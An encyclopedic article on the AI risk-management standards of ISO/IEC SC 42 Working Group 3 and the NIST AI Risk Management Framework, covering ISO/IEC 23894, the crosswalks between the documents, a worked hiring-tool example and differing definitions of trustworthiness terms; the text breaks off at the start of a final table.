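# ISO/IEC SC 42 Working Group 3 standards and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

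## The NIST framework, Working Group 3 and the documents each has published

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 23894 are voluntary guides to managing the risks of artificial intelligence, for organisations in any sector that develop, sell or use it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published version 1.0 of the AI RMF as NIST AI 100-1 on 26 January 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which issue international technical standards, published ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2023. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, has a working group on trustworthiness, Working Group 3 (WG 3), which drafted the document.

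Risk management in this sense is an organisational routine. For example, a company that wants to screen job applications with a machine-learning model works out who could be harmed by the model's errors, estimates how likely and how serious the harm is, decides what to do about it and keeps checking after launch. General methods for this existed long before 2023, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) argues for separate AI guidance because AI systems differ from ordinary software. The data behind them can change over time and alter their behaviour unexpectedly, and their complexity makes failures hard to detect. Harm can also depend on who operates a system and in what social setting, which cannot be determined by inspecting the code.

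### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. To draft it, NIST issued a request for information, took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops and many smaller meetings with companies, public bodies and other interested groups.

NIST describes the AI Risk Management Framework as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so a hospital, a bank and a software start-up can each adopt as much of it as they find useful. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST issues no certificates for it. NIST treats the framework as a living document and is now revising version 1.0.

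The framework has two parts. Part 1 deals with the nature of AI risk, the intended readers and the qualities that an organisation should look for in a system. NIST names seven of these trustworthiness characteristics:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, with harmful biases under management

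Part 2, the Core, is about practice. It has four functions (GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE), which are divided into 19 categories and then 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short statement of an outcome the organisation should reach.

GOVERN covers the policies, responsibilities and working culture that an organisation needs whatever systems it runs. Under GOVERN 1.1, the organisation understands, manages and documents the legal and regulatory requirements that apply to its AI. MAP establishes the context and risks of a particular system. Under MAP 1.1, a team records, among other things, the system's intended purposes and the setting in which it will operate. MEASURE covers analysing, testing and tracking the system's risks, including an evaluation of fairness and bias with documented results (MEASURE 2.11). MANAGE covers decisions about those risks and responses to them. Under MANAGE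 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead.

NIST intends the GOVERN function to apply at every stage of an organisation's risk management, while teams can use MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE for a specific system at specific points in its life. The companion AI RMF Playbook suggests ways to put the subcategories into practice.

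### SC 42 and its working groups

ISO and IEC run their standards work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, which decided in 2017 to set up a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Its job is to write AI standards and to guide other ISO and IEC committees whose fields are starting to use AI. Its programme at first excluded "societal concerns", but the delegates in Beijing asked ISO's management board to lift that exclusion, and the board agreed. This allowed WG 3 to take on its later work on ethics.

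Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired SC 42 since it began, and ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 national bodies as full members, 26 as observers, 40 publications and 61 active projects as of September 2025.

Five working groups do most of SC 42's drafting. WG 1 covers foundations such as terminology, WG 2 covers data, and WG 3 covers trustworthiness. WG 4 collects examples of AI in use and writes guidance on applications, and WG 5 covers the computational side of AI.

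Six joint working groups, each shared with another ISO or IEC committee, handle subjects such as software testing, health informatics and functional safety.

WG 3 began as a study group under David Filip of Ireland and became a working group in October 2018, at SC 42's second plenary in Sunnyvale, California. Filip still leads it, and SC 42 has reappointed him as convenor for 2025 to 2027. The group's secretary, Aditya Mohan, also comes from the National Standards Authority of Ireland. Marta Janczarski, also of Ireland, succeeded Paul Cotton of Canada as convenor of WG 1 in 2025. WG 3 works largely through online meetings and held 41 of them between the plenaries of April and October 2024.

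### Standards, specifications and reports

SC 42 issues three types of document. An international standard requires the broadest agreement. National bodies vote on it as a draft international standard (DIS) and usually again as a final draft (FDIS). A technical specification (TS) is used when the technology is still developing or national bodies are not yet ready to agree on a full standard. It can contain requirements but goes through a less demanding ballot. A technical report (TR) contains no requirements, only information such as a survey of the methods in a field or a collection of examples.

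Work on each type of document also begins differently. At its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, SC 42 sent a proposed technical specification on the reliability of AI systems to a twelve-week ballot, over objections from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, while a technical report on data profiles needed only a resolution of the meeting (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). The general rules are in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced a single edition for both organisations, in force from 5 October 2026, to replace the earlier text and its separate supplements.

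A document can be a full international standard and still contain nothing but advice. ISO/IEC 23894 is one of these.

### What Working Group 3 has published

Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, listed ten publications by October 2024. Seven of them form the core of the group's work.

| Document | Type and year | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Technical report, 2020 | Overview of trustworthiness: ways to build trust in AI systems, typical threats and possible remedies |
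| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Technical report, 2021 | Bias in AI systems and in decisions made with their help, including methods of measuring it |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical report, 2021 | Existing methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International standard, 2023 | How to choose and apply formal methods, which are techniques of mathematical proof, to show that a neural network is robust |
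| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | Technical report, 2022 | Overview of ethical and societal concerns |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | International standard, 2023 | A quality model: a common vocabulary of characteristics for specifying and evaluating AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | International standard, 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risk |

Working Group 3 surveyed its field before writing standards, and its publications up to 2022 are all descriptive technical reports. Their official scopes, which the standards distributor iTeh reproduces in *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3*, exclude any grading of trustworthiness from TR 24028 and any advocacy of particular values from TR 24368. The NIST AI RMF takes its definition of sustainability from TR 24368.

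The other three publications on Filip's list date from 2024 and have narrower subjects. TR 5469 covers functional safety, meaning the safety of equipment that depends on a control system working correctly. TS 25058 is about evaluating the quality of AI systems, and TS 8200 is about keeping automated systems under control. In October 2024 WG 3 followed up TR 24027 with TS 12791, which covers practical ways to reduce unwanted bias in classification and regression, two common machine-learning tasks.

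Two later publications cover explainability and transparency. TS 6254, published in September 2025, matches methods of explaining a model's behaviour to the needs of different people, from regulators to end users. A revised timetable had set a target date of December 2023. ISO/IEC 12792 is a full standard on transparency, with a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported it as "under publication" in September 2025, and by April 2026 iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* listed it among the 45 published documents.

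None of WG 3's other open projects had reached that catalogue by then. They include guidance on human oversight (42105), guidance on addressing ethical concerns (22443) and a third part of the robustness series. The ethics guidance also missed its deadline. It was due by early September 2025, when ETUC still listed it as being at the stage of preparing a committee draft. A second edition of the quality model, which will extend it to AI services, had a target date of 1 September 2026. WG 3 has also worked on a proposal about the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In an SC 42 ballot, 23 national bodies supported taking the proposal forward as a new project, 6 opposed it and 11 abstained.

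Several of SC 42's best-known documents come from groups other than WG 3. WG 1 wrote ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary most of the others rely on, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. WG 4 wrote ISO/IEC 5338, on AI system life cycle processes, and ISO/IEC 5339, on AI applications. SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) and its 2025 successor both place ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to assessing the impact of an AI system on people and society published in May 2025, under WG 1. It is easier to mistake for a WG 3 document because its subject is close to risk management and its editor, Peter Deussen of Germany, also edited ISO/IEC 23894.

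### The structure of ISO/IEC 23894

Work on ISO/IEC 23894 began before Congress passed the act that led to the AI RMF. SC 42 discussed a German proposal on risk assessment in October 2018, and a year later Deussen was already the editor of the new standard. The committee started from ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, which apply to any organisation and any kind of risk.

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), mirrors the clause structure of the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 and adds advice only where AI makes a difference. Elsewhere it refers the reader to the matching clause of ISO 31000. The clause on integrating risk management into the organisation, for example, consists only of that reference. The standard also takes its terms from ISO 31000, an ISO vocabulary of risk and ISO/IEC 22989. Someone who buys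 only this 26-page standard therefore has about half of what they need.

The definition of risk borrowed from ISO 31000 covers deviations from an organisation's objectives in either direction, so a loss and an unexpected benefit both count as risks. Safety standards generally use the word only for possible harm, and ISO/IEC warn that the two usages often cause misunderstanding.

Clause 4 sets out eight principles. For three of them (that risk management should be integrated, structured and customised) the standard has nothing to add to ISO 31000. The other five receive specific advice:

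- Inclusive: organisations should consult a wide range of people, who can help to spot problems in the data, define what counts as fair and say where a human should supervise the system.
- Dynamic: some AI systems go on learning and changing after release, and the law on AI changes too, so a single assessment soon goes out of date.
- Best available information: past experience with AI is thin. Developers should follow how customers use their systems, although contracts and intellectual property can limit what they are able to see.
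- Human and cultural factors: organisations should look at how a system interacts with existing patterns in society, with effects on matters such as privacy, employment and human rights.
- Continual improvement: organisations should keep up with new research and with the successes and failures of other AI systems.

Clause 5 covers the organisation, from leadership and the design of responsibilities to implementation, evaluation and improvement. The governing body decides how much risk the organisation is willing to take, and management identifies, assesses and treats the risks. Most of the additions for AI are reminders to senior managers. For instance, they should consider publicly stating their commitment to managing AI risk, and set aside specialist resources for it. They should also examine their contracts, because a system that keeps learning may stop meeting the supplier's guarantees.

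Clause 6 describes the risk management process. The organisation first defines the scope, the context and the criteria for judging risks. Next, it assesses the risks in three steps: identifying them, analysing their likelihood and consequences, and evaluating them against the criteria. It then treats the risks by selecting countermeasures and drawing up a plan for them. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout. Identification takes up the largest share of the clause, which makes sense because many firms that use AI are still unfamiliar with the ways it can fail.

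Three annexes support this process. Annex A lists common objectives for AI systems, Annex B lists common sources of risk, and Annex C gives an example of how the steps of risk management fit the life cycle of an AI system. All three are informative, so an organisation can treat them as checklists to adapt or ignore.

The rest of ISO/IEC 23894 is also advisory. Its scope is "guidance", its advice is phrased with "should", and it sets no requirements of its own that an auditor could certify. ISO/IEC 42001 does set requirements, and an organisation can have its AI management system audited and certified against them. It can use ISO/IEC 23894 to build the risk process within that system. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set rules for the auditors.

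## How the crosswalk matches the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 23894

A company that already uses the AI RMF may have customers who expect ISO/IEC 23894, or the reverse. A crosswalk lists the corresponding parts of the two documents so that the company can reuse its existing work. NIST released *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) as a draft for comment on the same day as the AI RMF, when ISO/IEC 23894 was still a final draft. INCITS/AI, the committee that prepares American positions for SC 42, wrote the current version from the published standard, and NIST lists it with the date 14 August 2025.

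### The August 2025 table

The revised crosswalk has one row for each function of the AI RMF. The last column of the table below shows which clauses INCITS/AI added to NIST's draft.

| Function | Matching clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 5.2 leadership; 5.3 integration; 5.4.1 to 5.4.5 design; 5.6 evaluation; 6.1 general | 5.6, 6.1 |
| MAP | 5.4.1 organisation and context; 6.3.2 to 6.3.4 scope, context and risk criteria; 6.4.2.2 assets; 6.4.2.3 risk sources; 6.4.2.4 events; 6.4.2.6 consequences; 6.4.3 risk analysis; 6.7 recording and reporting | 6.4.2.2 |
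| MEASURE | 5.7 improvement; 6.3.4 risk criteria; 6.4.2.5 controls; 6.4.3.2 and 6.4.3.3 assessment of consequences and likelihood; 6.4.4 risk evaluation; 6.6 monitoring and review; 6.7 recording and reporting | 6.4.4 |
| MANAGE | 5.5 implementation; 5.6 evaluation; 5.7 improvement; 6.5.2 and 6.5.3 risk treatment; 6.6 monitoring and review; 6.7 recording and reporting | 5.6 |

Each function corresponds to several clauses, and some clauses fall under more than one function. Recording and reporting (6.7) appears under MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE, which is reasonable because all three call for documentation. GOVERN also calls for documentation, but the crosswalk does not list 6.7 there. A company that has followed clause 6.7 has therefore done only a small part of each of several functions.

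INCITS/AI puts the identification of controls (6.4.2.5), meaning the safeguards against a risk, only under MEASURE. This placement also looks doubtful, because NIST asks organisations in MAP 4.2 of the AI RMF to identify and document the internal controls on a system's components. MEASURE 1.2 is about whether existing controls work.

### Changes from the 2023 draft

The most serious omission in NIST's draft was risk evaluation (6.4.4), in which an organisation compares the results of its risk analysis with its criteria. Without it, the draft went straight from analysing a risk to treating it. INCITS/AI has now placed this step under MEASURE. It also added clause 5.6 to both GOVERN and MANAGE. That clause has a similar name, but it covers evaluating the organisation's overall arrangements for managing risk rather than the risks of one system. Clause 6.1, new under GOVERN, recommends setting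 up risk processes for individual AI projects and passing lessons from them to the higher levels of the organisation.

In 2023 NIST marked eight clauses with the words "references ISO 31000:2018", so readers knew they would need to look there for guidance. The INCITS/AI revision also replaced these useful marks with a general note about how the two standards relate.

The marks mattered because several clauses contain only a reference to ISO 31000. In CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the European edition with identical wording, these are 5.3 (on integration), 5.4.2, 5.4.4, 5.4.5, 5.5, 5.6 and both parts of 5.7. Five of the nine clauses that INCITS/AI lists under GOVERN therefore contain no advice of their own. For example, someone who follows the crosswalk from GOVERN to the clause on allocating resources will find the guidance only in ISO 31000.

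NIST's marks did not always match the published text. NIST marked clause 5.4.3, on roles and responsibilities, but the standard adds there that senior management should identify who has authority to address AI risks and who is responsible for the processes.

### The missing match for clause 6.2

INCITS/AI states in a note that clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, does not map to the AI RMF. This is hard to accept. GOVERN 5 calls for "robust engagement with relevant AI actors", and GOVERN 5.1 recommends that organisations collect and use feedback from people outside the team about a system's effects on individuals and society. Clause 6.2 adopts the general advice on consultation in ISO 31000 and adds that AI can affect more people than the organisation first expected, including other parts of society. The wording differs, but an organisation could hardly follow GOVERN 5.1 without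 the consultation that clause 6.2 recommends.

INCITS/AI matched clause 5.4.5, on establishing communication and consultation, to GOVERN, so it is odd that it found no match for consultation itself. One possible defence is that consultation continues throughout the ISO/IEC process and so belongs to no single function, but recording also continues throughout, and INCITS/AI matched the recording clause in three places.

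The note is also incomplete, because the table leaves out the principles in clause 4, the general clauses 5.1 and 6.3.1, and the three annexes as well. Omitting 6.3.1 matters because it recommends a documented inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI. GOVERN 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, which is about as close a match as the two documents offer.

### A hiring tool under both documents

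Suppose an employer wants a tool that ranks job applicants and sends the highest-ranked to a recruiter. Both documents begin with context. Under MAP 1.1, the employer records the tool's purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the possible effects on applicants. Clauses 5.4.1, 6.3.2 and 6.3.3 of ISO/IEC 23894 cover similar topics. The tables in 5.4.1 suggest further points to check, such as who owns the training data if a supplier provides it, whether recruiters will lose expertise as they come to rely on the rankings, and how the tool's risks compare with those of the system it replaces.

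Next, the employer decides how much risk it will accept (MAP 1.5 and clause 6.3.4). It might require that women reach the shortlist at at least 80% of the rate for men with similar qualifications. Neither document supplies such a figure. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the AI RMF that defines risk, NIST declines to prescribe a tolerance. It expects organisations to follow their sector's rules where these exist and otherwise to set a reasonable limit.

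The employer then identifies what could go wrong. ISO/IEC 23894 divides this step into identifying assets, risk sources, events, controls and consequences. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) shows that Annex B covers risk sources such as machine learning, the level of automation and a lack of explainability. Here, the model may have learned from past decisions that favoured men, the employer may let it reject people without a human check, and the recruiter may be unable to see why an applicant ranked low. As a consequence, qualified women would lose the chance of a job, and the employer would lose good candidates and might face a discrimination claim. Under MAP 5.1, the employer estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, using evidence such as earlier uses of similar systems and public incident reports.

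The next step is testing. If 30% of the men and 21% of similarly qualified women reach the shortlist, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which fails the employer's own test. This work falls under MEASURE 2.11, the evaluation of fairness and bias, in the AI RMF, and under risk analysis (6.4.3) followed by risk evaluation (6.4.4) in ISO/IEC 23894.

Finally, the employer chooses a treatment. Under MANAGE 1.3, it can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a high-priority risk. The employer could retrain the model and test it again, or abandon the tool. Clauses 6.5.2 and 6.5.3 cover the choice and the plan for carrying it out. Under MANAGE 1.1, the employer must also decide whether deployment should go ahead. If it does, the employer continues monitoring and record-keeping under clauses 6.6 and 6.7 and MANAGE 4.1, and MEASURE 3.3 adds a way for rejected applicants to report problems and appeal.

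An employer could do all this once and file the same evidence under both documents. The work on fairness would be easier to find in the AI RMF, which has a subcategory for it. The process in clause 6 of ISO/IEC 23894 has no separate heading for fairness, so the employer has to include it in its criteria and list of risks.

### Limits of the table

Most of the links in this example do not appear in the crosswalk, because it only matches whole functions. INCITS/AI matches MEASURE, which has 22 subcategories, to nine clauses without linking individual subcategories to clauses, so readers have to find the counterpart of MEASURE 2.11 themselves.

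The crosswalk also does not rate how closely each clause matches the NIST framework. It lists clause 5.2, which advises senior managers to consider public statements about AI risk, in the same way as clause 5.3, which only points to ISO 31000. INCITS/AI does not explain its choices either, so readers have to open both documents to tell a close match from a loose one.

A completed crosswalk does not prove conformity, since neither document contains a test that an auditor could apply. The table is best used as an index for finding related passages.

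### Whose risk is managed

In the hiring example, bias hurts both the applicants and the employer. But suppose the bias breaks no law, nobody outside the company notices it, and the tool saves money. Whether the bias still counts as a risk depends partly on the definition of risk.

ISO/IEC 23894 uses the ISO 31000 definition of risk, which starts from the organisation's objectives. Under that definition, the savings are a good outcome, and the applicants' lost chances count only if fair treatment is one of the employer's objectives or affects one. NIST adapted its definition from the same standard and also allows for positive consequences, but it leaves out objectives and defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST also lists who can suffer harm: individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the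 planet. Under NIST's definition, the applicants' loss is a risk even if the employer never suffers for it.

The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of webinar slides, contrasts this with definitions based on deviations from an expected result. The slides give recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, for which the Act requires risk management. They also list ways in which ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 do not fit the Act, including their definition of risk, their focus on organisations rather than products, and their lack of sufficient requirements.

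Later that year, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed the criticism in a brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief argues that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act should address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It adds that a document containing only guidance cannot give a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators presume a product built to a recognised standard meets the law. The brief presents its authors' views, not an official Commission position. It draws on *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), which found that the international standards then under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements. Josep Soler Garrido and Tatjana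 Evas contributed to the analysis, the slides and the brief, so these are better read as one continuing argument than as independent assessments.

SC 42 does not appear to have published a direct reply, but the text of ISO/IEC 23894 partly addresses the criticism. It includes advice on human rights and other social effects, and it refers to risks to "the organization, individuals and societies". The critics are right that the definition of risk starts from objectives and that organizations cannot use the document to show compliance with the Act, but the standard does not ignore harm to people.

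ISO 31000 also allows its users to keep the two kinds of harm separate. ISO/IEC 27557, a guide to privacy risk that also builds on ISO 31000, separates the effect of data processing on an individual from the consequences for the organisation, such as damage to its reputation (scope statement, ISO/IEC 2022). A future edition of ISO/IEC 23894 could make the same separation more prominent while keeping the ISO 31000 structure.

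CEN and CENELEC, which issue European standards, adopted ISO/IEC 23894 without changes in February 2024, but they are writing a separate risk management standard for the EU AI Act. Later that year their AI committee declined to develop the separate standard jointly with ISO/IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The proposal for it, posted by BSI, the British standards body, was to compare ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act's article on risk management and fill the gaps. The resulting draft is prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which has a Slovenian edition dated July 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, still recommends ISO/IEC 23894 as a reference alongside prEN 18228 in its *Risk management guideline*.

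### Finer crosswalks for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005

Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for AI management systems, maps the NIST framework by subcategory, which makes it much more useful for a specific question. For MEASURE 2.11, the fairness test in the hiring example, Microsoft points to two provisions in Annex B, on assessing a system's impact on individuals and groups (B.5.4) and on society (B.5.5).

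Microsoft's crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 has inconsistent labels and some loose matches. It labels clause B.2.2 "Customers" in one row and "AI policy" in others, B.3.2 both "Management review inputs" and "AI roles and responsibilities", and 6.1.1 "Objective" in one place and "General" elsewhere. It lists at least one match for each of the 72 subcategories, which can give the impression that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the whole AI RMF. But GOVERN 1.7, on retiring AI systems safely, is matched only to a provision on operating and monitoring them.

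NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005*, which INCITS/AI supplied, reports gaps more readily. It compares the guide to AI impact assessment with the AI RMF's 19 categories and leaves 8 rows empty. These are workforce diversity (GOVERN 3), third-party software and data (GOVERN 6 and MAP 4), the choice of methods and metrics (MEASURE 1) and all four categories of MANAGE. The MANAGE rows are understandably blank, since an impact assessment describes how a system may affect people and leaves the treatment of risks to other processes. An organisation could use ISO/IEC 42005 to study how a hiring tool affects applicants, then use clause 6.5 of ISO/IEC 23894 to decide what to do about those effects.

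The 42005 table gives another reason to question the missing match for clause 6.2. In that table, INCITS/AI matches GOVERN 5 to a clause on identifying relevant interested parties, which is a narrower task than consulting them.

Both tables rely on drafts. Microsoft used the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and INCITS/AI used an earlier-stage draft (DIS) of ISO/IEC 42005, even though ISO/IEC had published 42005 three months before the date on the crosswalk. Users should check clause numbers and wording against the published editions.

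### NIST's roadmap and its list of crosswalks

When NIST published the AI RMF, it also published a roadmap for further work. The top priority was alignment with international standards and crosswalks to them, with six standards given as examples. NIST's current list of crosswalks covers three of the six: ISO/IEC 5338 (in a joint crosswalk with 5339), 42001 and 42005. NIST did not write any of these crosswalks.

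It lists no crosswalk to the other three: the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989, the overview of trustworthiness in TR 24028, and the guidance in ISO/IEC 38507 on how an organisation's governing body should oversee AI. NIST had not promised to produce all six. It offered them as examples, said that outside organisations might do the work, and made its own part depend on resources. The lack of a crosswalk to 22989 is still inconvenient, because someone comparing the documents has no official guide to where their terms differ.

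Anyone can submit a crosswalk for listing on NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page. It must map the AI RMF to a resource that is free on the internet, reflect the AI RMF accurately and contain no advertising. NIST staff check each submission against these conditions. The page states that a listing does not mean that NIST endorses the other resource, or that either document fully covers the other.

The accuracy rule mentions only the AI RMF side of a table, which may explain how Microsoft's wrong clause titles got through. The rule on free access seems to conflict with the list itself, because ISO/IEC 23894 costs 155 Swiss francs and NIST does not explain why it qualifies. This is an obstacle for small firms, which can get the crosswalk for free but need a paid copy of ISO/IEC 23894 and access to ISO 31000 to check it.

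## What the two sides mean by a trustworthy AI system

ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". A note to the definition lists twelve characteristics as examples, including reliability, security, privacy, safety, accountability and usability. Jeon's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a comparison of terms made for WG 3, reproduces the definition alongside many others.

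In Section 3 of the AI RMF, also published online as *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, NIST describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems instead of defining trustworthiness in a single sentence. It says that such systems often have to satisfy many criteria that matter to interested parties. Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency relate to all of them. NIST warns that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

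The ISO/IEC definition is stricter about evidence. An employer that cannot check whether its hiring tool protects applicants' privacy cannot claim to meet their expectations "in a verifiable way". Under MEASURE 1.1 of the AI RMF, the employer may leave a characteristic unmeasured if it documents the omission.

NIST is stricter about what makes an AI system trustworthy. The ISO/IEC definition doesn't specify whose expectations count or what they should include, so a system could qualify because its stakeholders expected very little. NIST lists fairness and explainability as characteristics of trustworthy AI, while neither is among the twelve examples in ISO/IEC 22989. Both sides accept that the relevant characteristics vary with the setting.

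### Where NIST's definitions come from

Most of the formal definitions in Section 3 come from ISO and IEC, but none of them comes from SC 42.

| Term in Section 3 | Source |
|---|---|
| Validation | ISO 9000:2015, on quality management |
| Reliability, accuracy, robustness, safety | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, quoted |
| Resilience | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, adapted |
| Privacy | NIST's own Privacy Framework |
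| Categories of bias | NIST Special Publication 1270 |
| Security, accountability, transparency, explainability, interpretability, fairness | NIST's own wording |

TS 5723 supplies five definitions and ISO 9000 supplies one. In a small slip, NIST introduces reliability as a term from "the same standard" as validation, which is ISO 9000, but cites TS 5723 for it.

SC 42's influence is in the executive summary, where NIST adapts its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and ISO/IEC 22989, and takes "professional responsibility" and sustainability from TR 24368. NIST evidently knew 22989, which also defines reliability, robustness and resilience, but it used TS 5723 for those terms and gives no reason for the choice.

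Working Group 13 of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, wrote TS 5723. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), WG 13 handles trustworthiness across information technology and leaves work on particular fields to the subcommittees, so TS 5723 is a general vocabulary. ISO (2022) lists it as nine pages long, defining trustworthiness for systems and their associated services and a selection of characteristics.

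WG 13 grew out of an advisory group that surveyed trustworthiness work across ISO, IEC and other bodies between December 2018 and September 2019. That group proposed a definition of trustworthiness for all of JTC 1, in almost the same words that SC 42 now uses. SC 42 and WG 13 share this definition but differ on some of the terms below it. NIST borrowed several of those terms from WG 13 but did not adopt the shared definition.

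WG 13 may still revise its terminology. Its main project, an overview of trustworthiness numbered ISO/IEC 31303, reached the DIS stage in 2026. In September the group set up a subgroup to look for gaps between the vocabularies of its projects. Its convenor announced his resignation just before that meeting, and the call for a successor is not due until spring 2027.

### Six terms side by side

The SC 42 definitions below come from ISO/IEC 22989, except for safety. Jeon's matrix shows no definition of safety in 22989, so the table uses the one in TR 24028, WG 3's overview of trustworthiness.

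| Term | AI RMF | SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions" | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" |
| Robustness | Maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Maintaining performance "under any circumstances" |
| Resilience | Withstanding unexpected events or changes, or keeping functions running and degrading "safely and gracefully" where necessary | Recovering "quickly following an incident" |
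| Safety | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" |
| Transparency | The extent to which people interacting with a system can obtain information about it and its outputs | Making "appropriate information" about a system available to "relevant stakeholders" |
| Bias | No single definition, but three categories: systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive | A "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others |

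The same tool could pass a robustness test under one definition and fail it under the other. Suppose a hiring tool picks the better-qualified of two applicants 90% of the time when their CVs are typed, translated or laid out in columns, but only 60% of the time when the CVs are photographed with a phone. A tester using NIST's definition could call the tool robust if photographs are rare, and the employer would document the limitation under MEASURE 2.5. The tool fails under the definition in 22989 because "any circumstances" includes photographed CVs.

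Taken literally, the SC 42 definition of robustness in ISO/IEC 22989 is impossible to meet, because a tester can always think of another circumstance. The formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2 can prove that a neural network is robust over a range of inputs, but someone has to choose the range. In practice, a tester using 22989 would draw up a list of conditions, as would one using the NIST framework, so the two tests would be similar. The wording matters more in a contract, where a supplier that promises robustness as defined in 22989 has promised more than it can demonstrate.

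NIST also expects a robust system to limit harm to people in unexpected settings. If the tool recognised that it could not read a photograph and passed the application to a recruiter, it would do well by this measure. This would not count towards robustness under ISO/IEC 22989, because the tool would have stopped performing its task.

The tool can also be reliable under one definition but not the other. Many systems built on generative models give different answers to the same input. If the tool ranks an applicant third on Monday and sixth on Tuesday with nothing changed, its results are hardly "consistent", as 22989 requires. Under NIST's definition, the tool is reliable if it performs as required over a stated period, so both rankings are acceptable if the only requirement is that qualified applicants reach a shortlist of ten. NIST's definition is easier to test because the tester must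 state a period and conditions, but how demanding the test is depends on the requirement.

The two definitions of resilience differ mainly on speed. A tool that switches to a limited but safe mode for a week after a cyberattack is resilient by NIST's main description, but probably not under ISO/IEC 22989, because it has not recovered quickly. A tool that crashes and restarts within a minute is resilient under ISO/IEC 22989. Whether it is resilient under NIST's framework is less clear, because the same passage later describes resilience simply as the ability to return to normal function.

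The two definitions of safety are closer than they look. NIST's does not mention tolerable risk, but MEASURE 2.6 calls for the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance. The bigger problem is within TR 24028, which takes its definition of safety from a guide to safety standards and its definition of risk from ISO 31000, where risk means any effect of uncertainty on objectives. Together, these definitions would make an intolerable budget overrun a safety failure, which WG 3 almost certainly did not intend.

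The two definitions of transparency cover different audiences. NIST's covers people who interact with a system, even unknowingly, which seems to include job applicants ranked by software. Under ISO/IEC 22989, an employer could give a full technical file to a regulator and nothing to applicants, and still argue that it had informed the "relevant stakeholders". A regulator who never uses the tool falls within the ISO/IEC definition but outside NIST's. ISO/IEC 22989 also separately defines transparency for organisations, in terms of how they communicate their activities and decisions.

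Both SC 42 and NIST would count a systematic gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates as bias. NIST's categories also cover the people around the system. If recruiters trust the rankings too much, NIST would treat this as human-cognitive bias even when it harms every group of applicants equally. The SC 42 definition would not apply in that case, because no one is treated differently from anyone else. NIST adds that removing harmful bias does not by itself make a system fair, since people with disabilities may still be unable to use it.

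### The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339

INCITS's April 2024 crosswalk, which NIST publishes, compares the seven characteristics with the trustworthiness section of ISO/IEC 5339, SC 42's guidance on AI applications. The other standard in the crosswalk, ISO/IEC 5338, covers life cycle processes and is not part of this comparison.

| AI RMF characteristic | Matching part of ISO/IEC 5339 |
|---|---|
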